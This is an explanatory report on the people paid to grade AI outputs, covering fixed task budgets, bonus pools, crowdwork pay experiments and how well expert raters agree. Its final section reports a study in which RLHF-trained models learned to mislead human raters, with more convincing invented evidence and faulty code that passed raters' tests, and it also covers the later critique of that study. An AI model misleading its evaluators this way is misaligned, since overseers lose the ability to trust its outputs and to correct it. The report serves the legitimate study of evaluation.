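# Human raters of AI outputs under fixed reward pools: incentives, measurement limits and distorted grades

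## Who grades model outputs and where the money is fixed

Companies that develop AI models pay people, called raters, to grade or compare outputs such as chatbot answers, computer code and search results. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports that the payroll firm Deel put the workforce that trains AI systems at more than 70,000 people across over 600 organisations, with 58% of them in the United States. Many raters never deal with the developer whose model they grade. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research centre SOMO of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such intermediaries.

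A developer or vendor often fixes the budget for a grading job before grading starts. The rule for dividing that budget among raters determines what a rater gains by reading carefully. A fixed budget can leave raters without the time or the incentive to judge well. Economists and computer scientists have studied the resulting errors and the payment rules that might reduce them.

### What raters do and where their grades go

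In the basic task, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In other tasks, raters score a response against a rubric (a written list of criteria), check the facts in an answer, or try to provoke a model into a harmful reply. On one OpenAI assignment, Project Lily, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies on criteria that include flattery of the user. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which draws on reporting by the news site 404 Media, also reports that some OpenAI-related projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

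Developers use these grades mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the method into four steps:

1. Raters rank several outputs of a model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several raters have ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the results. This second model predicts which output people prefer and can score any output, including ones that no rater has seen.
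4. The developer adjusts the original model so that outputs with high scores become more likely.

Some related methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, omit the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

The third step needs a rule that turns choices between pairs into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If output A has the score a and output B the score b, then

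P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer A. The gap that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If 88 prefer A, the gap is about 2, and if they split evenly, it is zero. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable under this formula.

Chatbot Arena, a public website, used the same arithmetic to rank whole models. It showed visitors answers from two unnamed models, asked which was better, and computed each model's score from its wins and losses. Visitors were not paid. Unlike mistakes in RLHF grades, which change what a model learns to write, mistakes in these votes change a model's rank.

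What counts as a good grade depends on what the developer wants from the rater, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority of their own over the model's behaviour, as representatives of the public. A rater who guesses is of no use in any of these roles. Designers who only want their own judgement extended can test raters against their own answers. Agreement among raters is a sensible check when everyone is aiming at one right answer, but it misleads when the developer wants to learn how opinion divides, because honest raters in the minority then look like bad raters.

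### Three kinds of fixed pool

The sums in the following examples are invented.

A **fixed task budget** is a sum set in advance for a grading job, so that a rater earns no more by taking more care over each item. Suppose a vendor has $2,000 for 1,000 comparisons and offers $2 for each. A rater who spends four minutes on each comparison earns $30 an hour, but if she spends eight minutes because she looks up the claims in both answers, she earns $15. Careless grading harms the buyer of the grades and the people who later use the model, but it affects the rater only if somebody catches the error. Workers have described this arrangement in commercial rating at some length.

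A **shared bonus pool** is a fixed sum that raters divide according to their scores relative to one another. If ten raters share $1,000 in proportion to their measured accuracy and all score 80 points, each receives $100. If one makes less effort and scores 40, that rater receives about $53 and the other nine receive about $105 each. But if all ten make less effort and score 40, each still receives $100, and the employer pays the same $1,000 for less accurate ratings. The workers' accounts below describe hourly rates, task rates and penalties. They do not establish that AI companies use shared pools, so the reasoning about such pools has to draw on theory and experiments.

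An **allocation pool** is a fixed sum that raters' grades divide among the makers of the graded outputs or projects. In a hypothetical pool, five jurors split $100,000 among four projects, and each project receives the average of the shares they give it. Four jurors study the projects and give them 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The fifth reads nothing and gives each project 25%. The averages become 37, 29, 21 and 13%, so the strongest project gets $3,000 less, and the weakest $3,000 more, than under the other four jurors' split. The fifth juror loses nothing and the fund still pays out $100,000, so the loss falls on the makers of the better projects. The documented cases are public funding rounds such as Deep Funding, whose jurors compared open-source software projects. In ordinary RLHF work, the grades steer a model's training and do not divide a prize.

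### Rating work under a fixed task budget

The fullest source on raters' conditions in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released it on 30 September 2025. The researchers surveyed 160 data workers, whose jobs also included content moderation and writing, between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They distributed the survey through social media and worker networks, so respondents selected themselves, and people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The survey's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the exact figures for the trade as a whole.

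Some raters are paid per task. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pays its contractors this way, according to Arends. Others earn an hourly wage, but their employers often limit how long they can spend on each task by setting an "average estimated time". Of the respondents to the union survey, 69% had to meet such times, and more than half of these said the times were often too short for accurate work. A third of respondents skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason.

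Several workers told the interviewers that they weren't paid for time beyond the limit. A Telus worker said they had five minutes to check a video that might run for three hours, and expected to be paid for only five minutes if the check took ten. Two other Telus raters said they earned $14 an hour. At that wage, five minutes of work pays about $1.17, so a rater who takes ten minutes effectively earns $7 an hour. The time limit therefore fixes the pay for each item, even though the wage is hourly.

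On some Outlier projects the penalty was harsher. A former worker said that a task expired after its maximum time and the rater was then paid nothing. On one project, raters had two hours to make a model fail, and those who did not lost the pay for both hours. A rater close to such a deadline has a strong reason to submit whatever is ready.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also reports that platforms reduced pay for overtime. In 2026 the news site Bianet reported on "Victoria", a communications expert on a project for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and extra time went unpaid. These accounts support one another, but interviews cannot establish what share of raters lose pay this way.

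Some of the pressure to work quickly comes from the vendor's clients. A contractor at Digitive, a firm that supplies raters for Google projects, recalled a meeting where the man in charge told raters to get their times down because the company had not yet won the project. A vendor that competes on speed has an interest in tight time limits, even if they make ratings less accurate.

Raters also compete with one another for tasks. On Victoria's project, the workforce tripled, new tasks disappeared within seconds, and her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks combined. This resembles a shared pool, since a task one rater takes is unavailable to the others, but tasks go to whoever clicks first, regardless of the quality of their grades. In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they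 were paid for such time.

### Unclear standards and sudden removal

A rater who wants to do well has to know what the employer measures. Only 14% of respondents in the union survey called the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. One GlobalLogic worker had to rate AI responses with 97% accuracy, using documents that did not cover many of them. In a feature for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, Josh Dzieza described each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Unclear standards weaken any incentive based on them, because raters who cannot tell what raises their score have little reason to spend extra time on an item.

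Platforms can remove raters without explanation. Of the union survey's respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months until a manager intervened, and concluded that an automated flag had been the only cause. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), an article on the research of Julián Posada of Yale University, Outlier's terms let the company withhold pay during an investigation and close an account immediately for any reason. Whole projects also end abruptly. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex told Bianet that their team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project was over. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, reported that companies such as Mercor, a recruiter of expert raters, were cancelling thousands of contracts and restarting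 the work at much lower pay rates.

The threat of removal could make raters careful, but only if careful raters are less likely to be removed. People who see good work followed by an unexplained suspension have reason to doubt that.

Some of these disputes have reached the courts. Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law, and Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026. A suit in Texas alleges that Mercor deducted hours before paying its experts.

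### Advertised and actual pay

Advertised rates look far better than the wages in the union survey. AITraining.jobs, a job board that tracks the platforms' vacancies, gave a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. The figure comes from the board's own tally of 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms, which put typical pay between $35 and $150. *AI Training Coding Jobs*, from the same board, gives a median of $60 for software evaluation and discloses that the board may earn commissions on referrals.

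Pay depends heavily on the platform. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, median rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Pay also depends on the country. Infobae, citing Posada, gives Outlier's advertised maximum as $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

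Respondents to the union survey earned a median of $15 an hour. In the Deel figures that ITPro reported, 30% of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 for annotation work and only 6% earned more than $100. Advertised pay is higher partly because an advertisement for a few cardiologists can count as much on a job board as one for hundreds of generalists. Advertised hourly rates also leave out unpaid waiting and overruns.

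### Raters who cannot judge and raters who have no reason to

A poor grade may come from a rater who tried but could not tell which answer was better. In the union survey, 46% of respondents said they received, several times a week or more, tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised content if they lacked the expertise for it, but in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A larger bonus will not enable a rater without medical expertise to spot an error in a cardiology report, but training or more time might. A rule that sends such items to specialists might also help.

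Other raters are able to judge the outputs but do not make the effort. One contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media about choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Raters who hand their grading to an AI tool could often do it themselves, too. More training would do little to change how these raters work. Tying pay to checked quality is more likely to work, if the check is sound.

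Time limits make it harder to tell whether raters lack motive or means. A knowledgeable rater who is paid for five minutes on a long essay cannot judge it in that time and has no reason to continue unpaid. An employer could separate the causes by varying one condition at a time. If accuracy rises with a larger bonus and the same amount of time, the raters lacked motive. If it rises only with more paid time or better instructions, they lacked the means.

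Reviewers may not be able to judge the work they check. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response. When workers appealed such marks, managers often advised them to raise their average by doing more tasks. If a bonus had depended on that reviewer's marks, the expert would have earned more by repeating the reviewer's mistake.

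## What a rater gains by grading carefully

Suppose that a rater can tell which of two outputs is better if she makes the effort. Whether she does depends on how much effort it takes and how much it adds to her pay. Her employer receives only the grade, so it cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a considered choice. Economists call this a hidden-effort problem, or moral hazard: one side pays for effort that it cannot observe, and the burden of making that effort falls on the other side.

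### Careful and careless grades

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who compares pairs of outputs and treats each pair either carefully or carelessly. When careful, she reports her true preference, which may differ from another careful rater's because people disagree. When careless, she flips a coin. Her care rate, written η (the Greek letter eta), is the share of pairs that she treats carefully. If a share p of careful raters would pick output A, a rater with care rate η picks it with probability

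P(A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer A, but the actual raters have a care rate of 60% and otherwise choose at random. They pick A in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of cases. Hiring more such raters brings the result closer to 68%, not 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% share means a score gap of about 1.39, and a 68% share means a gap of about 0.75. The reward model would therefore learn little more than half of A's true advantage. A would still score higher than B, but it might not if careless raters followed a shortcut instead of choosing at random.

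The model leaves out a good deal. For example, it uses the same care rate for every item a rater grades, although a tired person probably skims the longest ones. Liu and colleagues list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes of poor grades, and they do not assume bad intent.

Her choice depends on the difference between the value of her pay and the cost of her effort:

U = G(w) − E(η)

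Here w is the payment, G(w) is what the money is worth to her, and E(η) is the burden of working at care rate η. Liu and colleagues assume this burden grows faster as care approaches 100%, so going from 95% to 96% takes at least as much extra effort as any earlier one-point step. If w is a fixed sum, G(w) is the same whatever she does, while E(η) is lowest when η is zero. A rater who cares only about money and effort therefore takes no care and chooses every grade by coin flip.

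The employer may also want less than perfect care. In an invented example, a care rate of η on a batch costs the rater $100η² in effort and is worth $120η to the employer. Full care would cost $100 and leave a surplus of $20. A care rate of 60% would cost $36, be worth $72 and leave $36, the largest possible surplus. An employer who could observe care would ask for 60% and pay accordingly. Liu and colleagues call this ideal the first-best and measure real payment schemes by how far they fall short of it. If the employer in this example pays a flat fee and cannot observe care, the rater takes no care.

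### Skimming for a fixed fee

A rater gains less by skimming when the number of comparisons is fixed than when it is unlimited. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she earns $2 per comparison and her time is worth $20 an hour elsewhere. She earns $20 an hour if she spends six minutes on each comparison, and $120 an hour if she skims each in one minute, for as long as the comparisons last. When the number is fixed, the five minutes she saves on each comparison are worth $1.67. When it is unlimited, she can use those five minutes to skim five more comparisons and earn $10, six times as much.

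The employer can check some items and penalise failures. For the penalty to deter skimming, it must satisfy

penalty × share of items checked × rise in the chance of failing ≥ saving from skimming

If the employer checks 5% of items and skimming raises the chance of failing a check by 40 percentage points, the penalty needed to deter skimming is at least $1.67 / (0.05 × 0.40), or about $83, the pay for almost 42 comparisons. The minimum penalty falls to $21 if the employer checks 20% of items. Even if the employer checks every item, it is $4.17, more than twice the fee, so only refusing to pay for failed comparisons will not deter a skimmer.

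The 40-point figure fits the coin-flip model if 90% of careful raters agree with the check's answer, since a careful rater then fails 10% of checks and a coin-flipper fails 50%. When the outputs are closer in quality, careful raters fail more often and are harder to tell apart from coin-flippers. The table keeps the check rate at 5% and the saving at $1.67.

| Careful raters who agree with the checked answer | Rise in failures from coin-flipping | Penalty needed | Careful rater's expected loss per item |
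|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 points | $67 | $0 |
| 90% | 40 points | $83 | $0.42 |
| 70% | 20 points | $167 | $2.50 |

In the bottom row, a careful rater would expect to lose more in penalties than she earns in fees. More frequent checks would allow a smaller penalty, but she would incur it more often, so her expected loss would stay at $2.50. She would do better only if the employer chose check items with clearer answers or judged her on many checks together.

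A fixed budget limits how much the employer can reward raters for passing single checks. Suppose the employer replaces the $2 fee with a payment of about $44 for each passed check, and checks 5% of items. A careful rater passes 90% of checks, so she still earns about $2 per comparison on average. A rater who flips a coin passes half and earns about $1.11. The careful rater therefore earns an extra $0.89 per comparison, roughly half of what her care costs her. A reward large enough to close that gap would require a larger budget.

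Platforms seldom fine a rater $83, but they can remove her from the project, and the cost of removal depends on how much better the job is than her alternatives. A careful rater who earns $20 an hour, and whose time is worth $20 elsewhere, loses nothing if she is removed. If the fee were $3 per comparison, she would earn $30 an hour and lose $10 for every hour of work that remained. If more than about eight hours remained, removal would cost her at least $83. Higher flat pay can therefore encourage care without a bonus, if bad work leads to removal. The unexplained suspensions that raters reported to AWU-CWA and TechEquity weaken the link between bad work and removal.

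### How a shared pool thins the reward

In a shared bonus pool, what a rater gains from a better score also depends on how many others share the money. Suppose that n raters divide a pool of B dollars in proportion to their scores, and that all of them have the same score s. If one rater raises her score by a point, she gains about

B(n − 1) / (n²s)

The extra point adds B/(ns) to her payment. It also raises the total by which the employer divides the pool, which reduces her payment by B/(n²s).

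When ten raters share $1,000, a rater who scores 10% better than the others earns about $9 more than she would by matching them. Among 100 raters, she earns about $1 more. If she values her time at $20 an hour, she would spend up to 27 extra minutes on the whole batch to earn the $9, but only three to earn the $1. If an employer goes from ten raters to thirty without enlarging the pool, the gain falls to about $3.20.

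The incentive weakens in a larger group because the pool is fixed, not because more raters are competing. If the employer raises the pool to $10,000 when the group grows to 100, a 10% better score earns about $9.90 extra, slightly more than it did in a group of ten. An employer who does not know how many raters will join could keep the incentive steady by promising a pool of a fixed amount per rater.

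Guessing also earns a good part of what careful work would when the score is plain accuracy. On two-way comparisons with clear answers, a rater who flips a coin gets about 50% right. If nine careful raters score 90 and a tenth guesses and scores 50, the guesser still receives $58, compared with $100 for careful work. If the batch has 100 comparisons and guessing saves five minutes on each, she gives up $42 to save time worth $167. The pool would have to be about $4,000 for the extra payment to match the value of the time careful grading takes.

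### Experiments on pay and quality

Long before people were hired to rate chatbots, researchers were testing whether better pay produces better work, many of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers post small paid tasks. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe two experiments by Mason and Watts from 2009, in which workers earned a fixed sum per task and could do as many tasks as they liked. Workers on higher rates completed more tasks, but their work was no better. In a survey afterwards, workers on higher rates also named a higher sum as fair pay for the task, and workers at every rate thought they deserved more than they had received. Yin and colleagues find the lack of improvement unsurprising, because a worker on a fixed fee does best by meeting the minimum standard and moving on.

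Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which they had planted 20 spelling errors. The base payment was $0.50. Some workers had no bonus, some received an extra $1 whatever they did, and some could earn the $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Within each group, about half the workers were also told that finding one error would secure the base payment. The others had no such guarantee, and a customer on Mechanical Turk can normally reject poor work, which costs the worker the payment and lowers her approval rating.

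Among workers without the guarantee, those with the conditional bonus and those who received the extra $1 unconditionally both found 1.3 more errors on average than those with no bonus. The conditional bonus was much cheaper, with an average total payment of $0.97 per worker against $1.50. The guarantee made people less careful, reducing the number of errors found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional bonus.

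A flat payment thus worked partly like a bonus, because workers believed they could lose it. Ho and colleagues write the worker's expected gain from producing quality q as

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, c(q) is the cost of the work, and the two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about being paid. To take an invented case with no bonus, suppose careful work costs a worker $0.30 in extra effort, and she thinks it raises her chance of acceptance from 70% to 95%. At a base payment of $0.50, care is worth $0.125 to her and she skims. At $1.50 it is worth $0.375 and she reads carefully. If the customer guarantees acceptance, care is worth nothing at any rate of pay.

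These beliefs may also explain why Mason and Watts saw no improvement. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies either used tasks easy enough for people to do well at low pay or gave instructions that specified what counted as acceptable work. The workers in Ho and colleagues' own study had to guess what was acceptable.

Vague standards can apparently make people work harder. In a follow-up with 585 workers, Ho and colleagues offered some a bonus for finding five errors and others a bonus for finding 25% of the errors that other workers had found. There were 20 planted errors, so the two targets were nearly the same, but workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more errors. This result is weak grounds for rating companies to keep their standards obscure, because the workers did one short task and had reason to think that finding more errors improved their chance of the bonus.

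### The size of the bonus

When Ho and colleagues varied the bonus for proofreading, $0.05 brought almost no improvement over no bonus, while $0.50 and $1 brought clear gains. Across all the amounts, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found. The target for earning the bonus mattered less, as long as workers thought they could reach it. Thresholds of 25% and 75% gave similar results, but a bonus for finding every error that the others had found did not produce significantly better results than no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up.

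*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk, and its results for performance bonuses were disappointing. The size of the bonuses helps to explain this, since Ho and colleagues point out that they were only $0.03 on a base of $0.30. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers, an idea that peer prediction develops much further.

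Once a bonus is large relative to base pay, raising it further may not improve the quality of work or the effort workers make. Yin and colleagues paid a base of one cent per task and a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. One task was to click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and the other was to find five differences between two pictures. They analysed 100 workers in each condition and found no significant difference in quality or effort between the four bonus levels. Every worker could earn a bonus of at least four times the base, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without one.

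Changing the bonus between two consecutive tasks did affect performance. When the bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents, workers improved by 49 clicks more than those who stayed at 4 cents. When it fell from 32 to 4 cents, workers did worse by 36 clicks relative to the same 4-cent group and found 0.62 fewer of the five differences. Yin and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that people judge the second payment against the first. If raters of model outputs react similarly, a company that restarts a project at a lower rate, as Mercor reportedly did, may get less careful work than one that paid the lower rate from the beginning. However, two short tasks are weak evidence for predicting how people will behave over months of work.

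### Tasks on which extra effort helps

Performance bonuses improved work on two of the four tasks that Ho and colleagues tried, proofreading and deciding whether two images were identical. In the image task, workers who could earn an extra $1 for getting 80% of 20 pairs right did better than workers who received the extra dollar regardless of their score. Bonuses did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks, in which 220 workers transcribed handwriting and 400 transcribed accented speech.

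Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the words correctly in the handwriting task, which was easy. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4% on the harder speech task, which left plenty of room to improve. Yet bonuses with three different thresholds all failed to raise it significantly, probably because people could not make out the words however hard they listened.

Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. They suggest that an employer run a small pilot at fixed pay and plot each worker's time against the quality of the work. In their proofreading task, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found, while in both transcription tasks time and quality were not significantly related. The pilot is cheap, but its results can be misleading, because conscientious people may take longer and also do better for other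 reasons. Randomly giving some workers more paid time would be a stronger test.

Rating model outputs probably mixes the two kinds of work. An extra five minutes may let a rater run a piece of code or look up a date, but it may not improve her choice between two equally accurate poems. Where careful people disagree, an employer has no single answer to use in measuring whether the extra time improved her grades.

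A more recent experiment did use raters of model outputs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to pick the safer of two chatbot responses. Each rater did nine comparisons and could earn a bonus of half the base payment by answering two hidden check questions correctly. The experiment compared types of check question and offered every rater the same pay, so it does not show whether a larger bonus would have made them more careful.

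### Other motives and the case for flat pay

Raters also have reasons besides money to work well. Ho and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting the cost of good work be negative for someone who enjoys the task or takes satisfaction in doing it properly. In the skimming example, a rater who values a job well done at more than $1.67 per comparison needs no penalty to grade carefully. A skilled programmer may dislike approving broken code, and a doctor may not want a chatbot to repeat dangerous advice.

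Payment can interfere with such motives. In a 2000 experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, summarised by Ho and colleagues, students answered 50 IQ test questions. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved their results, but students offered a very small bonus did worse than those offered none. One explanation is that a token payment makes people see the task as a badly paid job rather than a matter of pride. Psychologists dispute this account, and Ho and colleagues did not find that their own five-cent bonus did harm. Either way, a bonus too small to notice is not worth offering.

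Bonuses can also misdirect effort. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers under several payment schemes on a difficult task and found that an employer can use financial incentives to trade quality for speed. A company that pays for speed may therefore get rushed work from people who would otherwise have been careful. A bonus tied to a bad measure of quality, such as marks from an Outlier reviewer who does not know the subject, does similar damage.

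People who dislike risk also value uncertain pay less than certain pay with the same average. Suppose a rater values money at the square root of the amount. A scheme that pays her $60 or $140 with equal chances costs the employer $100 on average, but she values it about as much as a certain $96. Either she accepts a worse deal, or the employer adds about $4 to keep her. The loss grows when much of the bonus depends on which items happen to be checked.

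A flat hourly wage with no limit per task removes the reward for rushing. In the skimming example, the rater would earn $2 for six minutes whether she spent them on one comparison or on six. The wage would not reward her for concentrating, but she would no longer lose money by taking her time, and ordinary professional pride might be enough to make her grade carefully. The wage need not cost more than a fee of $2 per comparison, since 1,000 comparisons at six minutes each take 100 hours, and both methods would then cost $2,000 if the wage were $20 an hour.

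This changes who bears the risk of slow work. If careful grading turns out to take eight minutes, the $2,000 runs out after 750 comparisons. The employer gets 250 fewer grades, but in the coin-flip model, 1,000 grades on a close question at a care rate of 60% carry only about as much information as 360 careful ones, even if the employer knows the care rate and corrects for it.

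## What raters cannot judge even when they try

Higher pay and more time improve a grade only if the rater can use them. The people who transcribed accented speech for Ho and colleagues apparently could not, and raters of model outputs face similar limits. An output may take hours to check or require knowledge they lack, and mistakes may be hard to spot in a fluent answer. On some questions, raters have no settled opinion to report. If an employer asks how much one piece of work added to a larger whole, the answer also depends on parts the rater never sees.

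### Long and technical outputs

Researchers usually test raters by giving several of them the same output and counting how often they agree. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this with tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people. The average comparison took more than an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

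A simple model gives an idea of how accurate such experts are. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each expert finds it independently with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

At 71% agreement, q is about 82%, so each expert would be wrong in roughly one comparison out of six after an hour's work. The true error rate could be lower, because experts could also call a tie, and a disagreement over two pieces of work that are about equally good is hardly an error. It could also be higher, because two experts who overlook the same flaw agree with each other and are both wrong.

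The budgets in the earlier examples are far too small for careful comparisons of this length. At $50 an hour, the median advertised rate on AITraining.jobs, $2,000 would pay for at most 40 of them instead of the 1,000 in those examples.

Experts agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow and factual. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts decided whether each output met criteria such as a correct figure or a required field. The experts reached 99.8% on the measure of agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues used. Chance alone would have produced about 58%, because outputs passed most of the criteria. An employer can therefore make grades more reliable by breaking a task into narrow, factual checks. But somebody still has to choose the checks, and a report can pass all of them and still be badly argued.

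Mathematical proofs are either valid or not, yet experts still disagree about them. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts graded models' work in graph theory, with the models prompted in two ways. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.57 for one way and 0.52 for the other. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.57 would mean that the experts agreed on 78.5% of the answers.

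When a human and an AI judge disagree about a proof, it is hard to tell which of them is wrong. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes 40 such disputes in which a stronger model, GPT-5.5, graded the proofs again without seeing the earlier grades. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human in 22 cases and with the AI judges in 18. Of the 15 proofs that a human had passed and the AI judges had failed, GPT-5.5 failed eight. Those eight may contain errors that the human missed, or the models may all have made the same mistake. The researchers looked only at disputed proofs, so the result does not give an error rate for human graders in general.

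Graders in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, but they also reported that AI-written summaries made them noticeably better at detecting errors, which suggests that they had been missing some before. Raters without the relevant training probably miss more. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, gives this as a reason for supplying AI judges with guidance from specialists, but it argues the point without measuring it.

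Specialists with the same training can also reach different verdicts for good reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers commonly treat 0.40 as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, partly because they differed over how directive a chatbot should be. Each had a coherent clinical philosophy, so an employer who penalised the outlier for carelessness would be penalising her professional judgement.

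Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) agreed much better on a similar subject, with a reliability of about 0.77. They sorted chatbots' handling of suicide risk into a few categories, such as best practice or high potential for harm. A more structured rubric may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also judged different material. Agreement was poor again in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), where five experts who rated AI analyses of company reports sometimes agreed less than chance would predict.

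Some high agreement figures come from asking raters to approve a score, which is easier than grading. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people with research experience read AI-written reports along with an AI judge's scores and reasons, and marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable. They accepted 97.5%. But someone who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may well call a 7 reasonable. The three trained graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) wrote their own rubrics for business cases, then found an AI judge's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time. An employer who asks raters to confirm a grade will see high agreement whether or not the raters could have produced that grade themselves.

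### Outputs that look better than they are

Raters can agree and all be wrong, so to count shared mistakes, researchers need outputs whose correctness they already know. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two kinds in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork to judge answers to questions about long passages. For each question, a model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and the rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They also gave ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and let them run it on their own test cases. Raters had a reason to try, since a correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

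Wen and colleagues compared outputs from before and after RLHF. Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although those outputs were barely more accurate. The table gives the error rates, and its last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
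|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters got worse at judging the trained model's outputs, but not because they made less effort. On reading questions they used the full three minutes in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540). Those programs were harder to read, so the students rating them relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

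A majority vote does not always correct errors of this kind. Suppose five raters judge a wrong answer independently and each has a 41% chance of accepting it. A majority accepts it about 33% of the time, so the vote is more reliable than a single rater. If each rater's chance of accepting it is 65%, a majority does so about 76% of the time, and the vote is less reliable than a single rater. Hiring more raters would push that 76% towards 100%.

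The study became a common example of ordinary training that teaches models to mislead people. Other researchers later found major bugs in its training code. In the reading task, the code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482, so in most cases the model could not have found the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score an argument only by how convincing it sounded. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

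The reviewers then reran one of the three training experiments, which used reading questions and the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could handle them, and had it reason step by step. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the bugs were probably not the only cause of the original result. The reviewers did not repeat the part with human raters or retrain models for the other two experiments. The original team replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that a reward model without the passage imitates a rater who has no time to read it.

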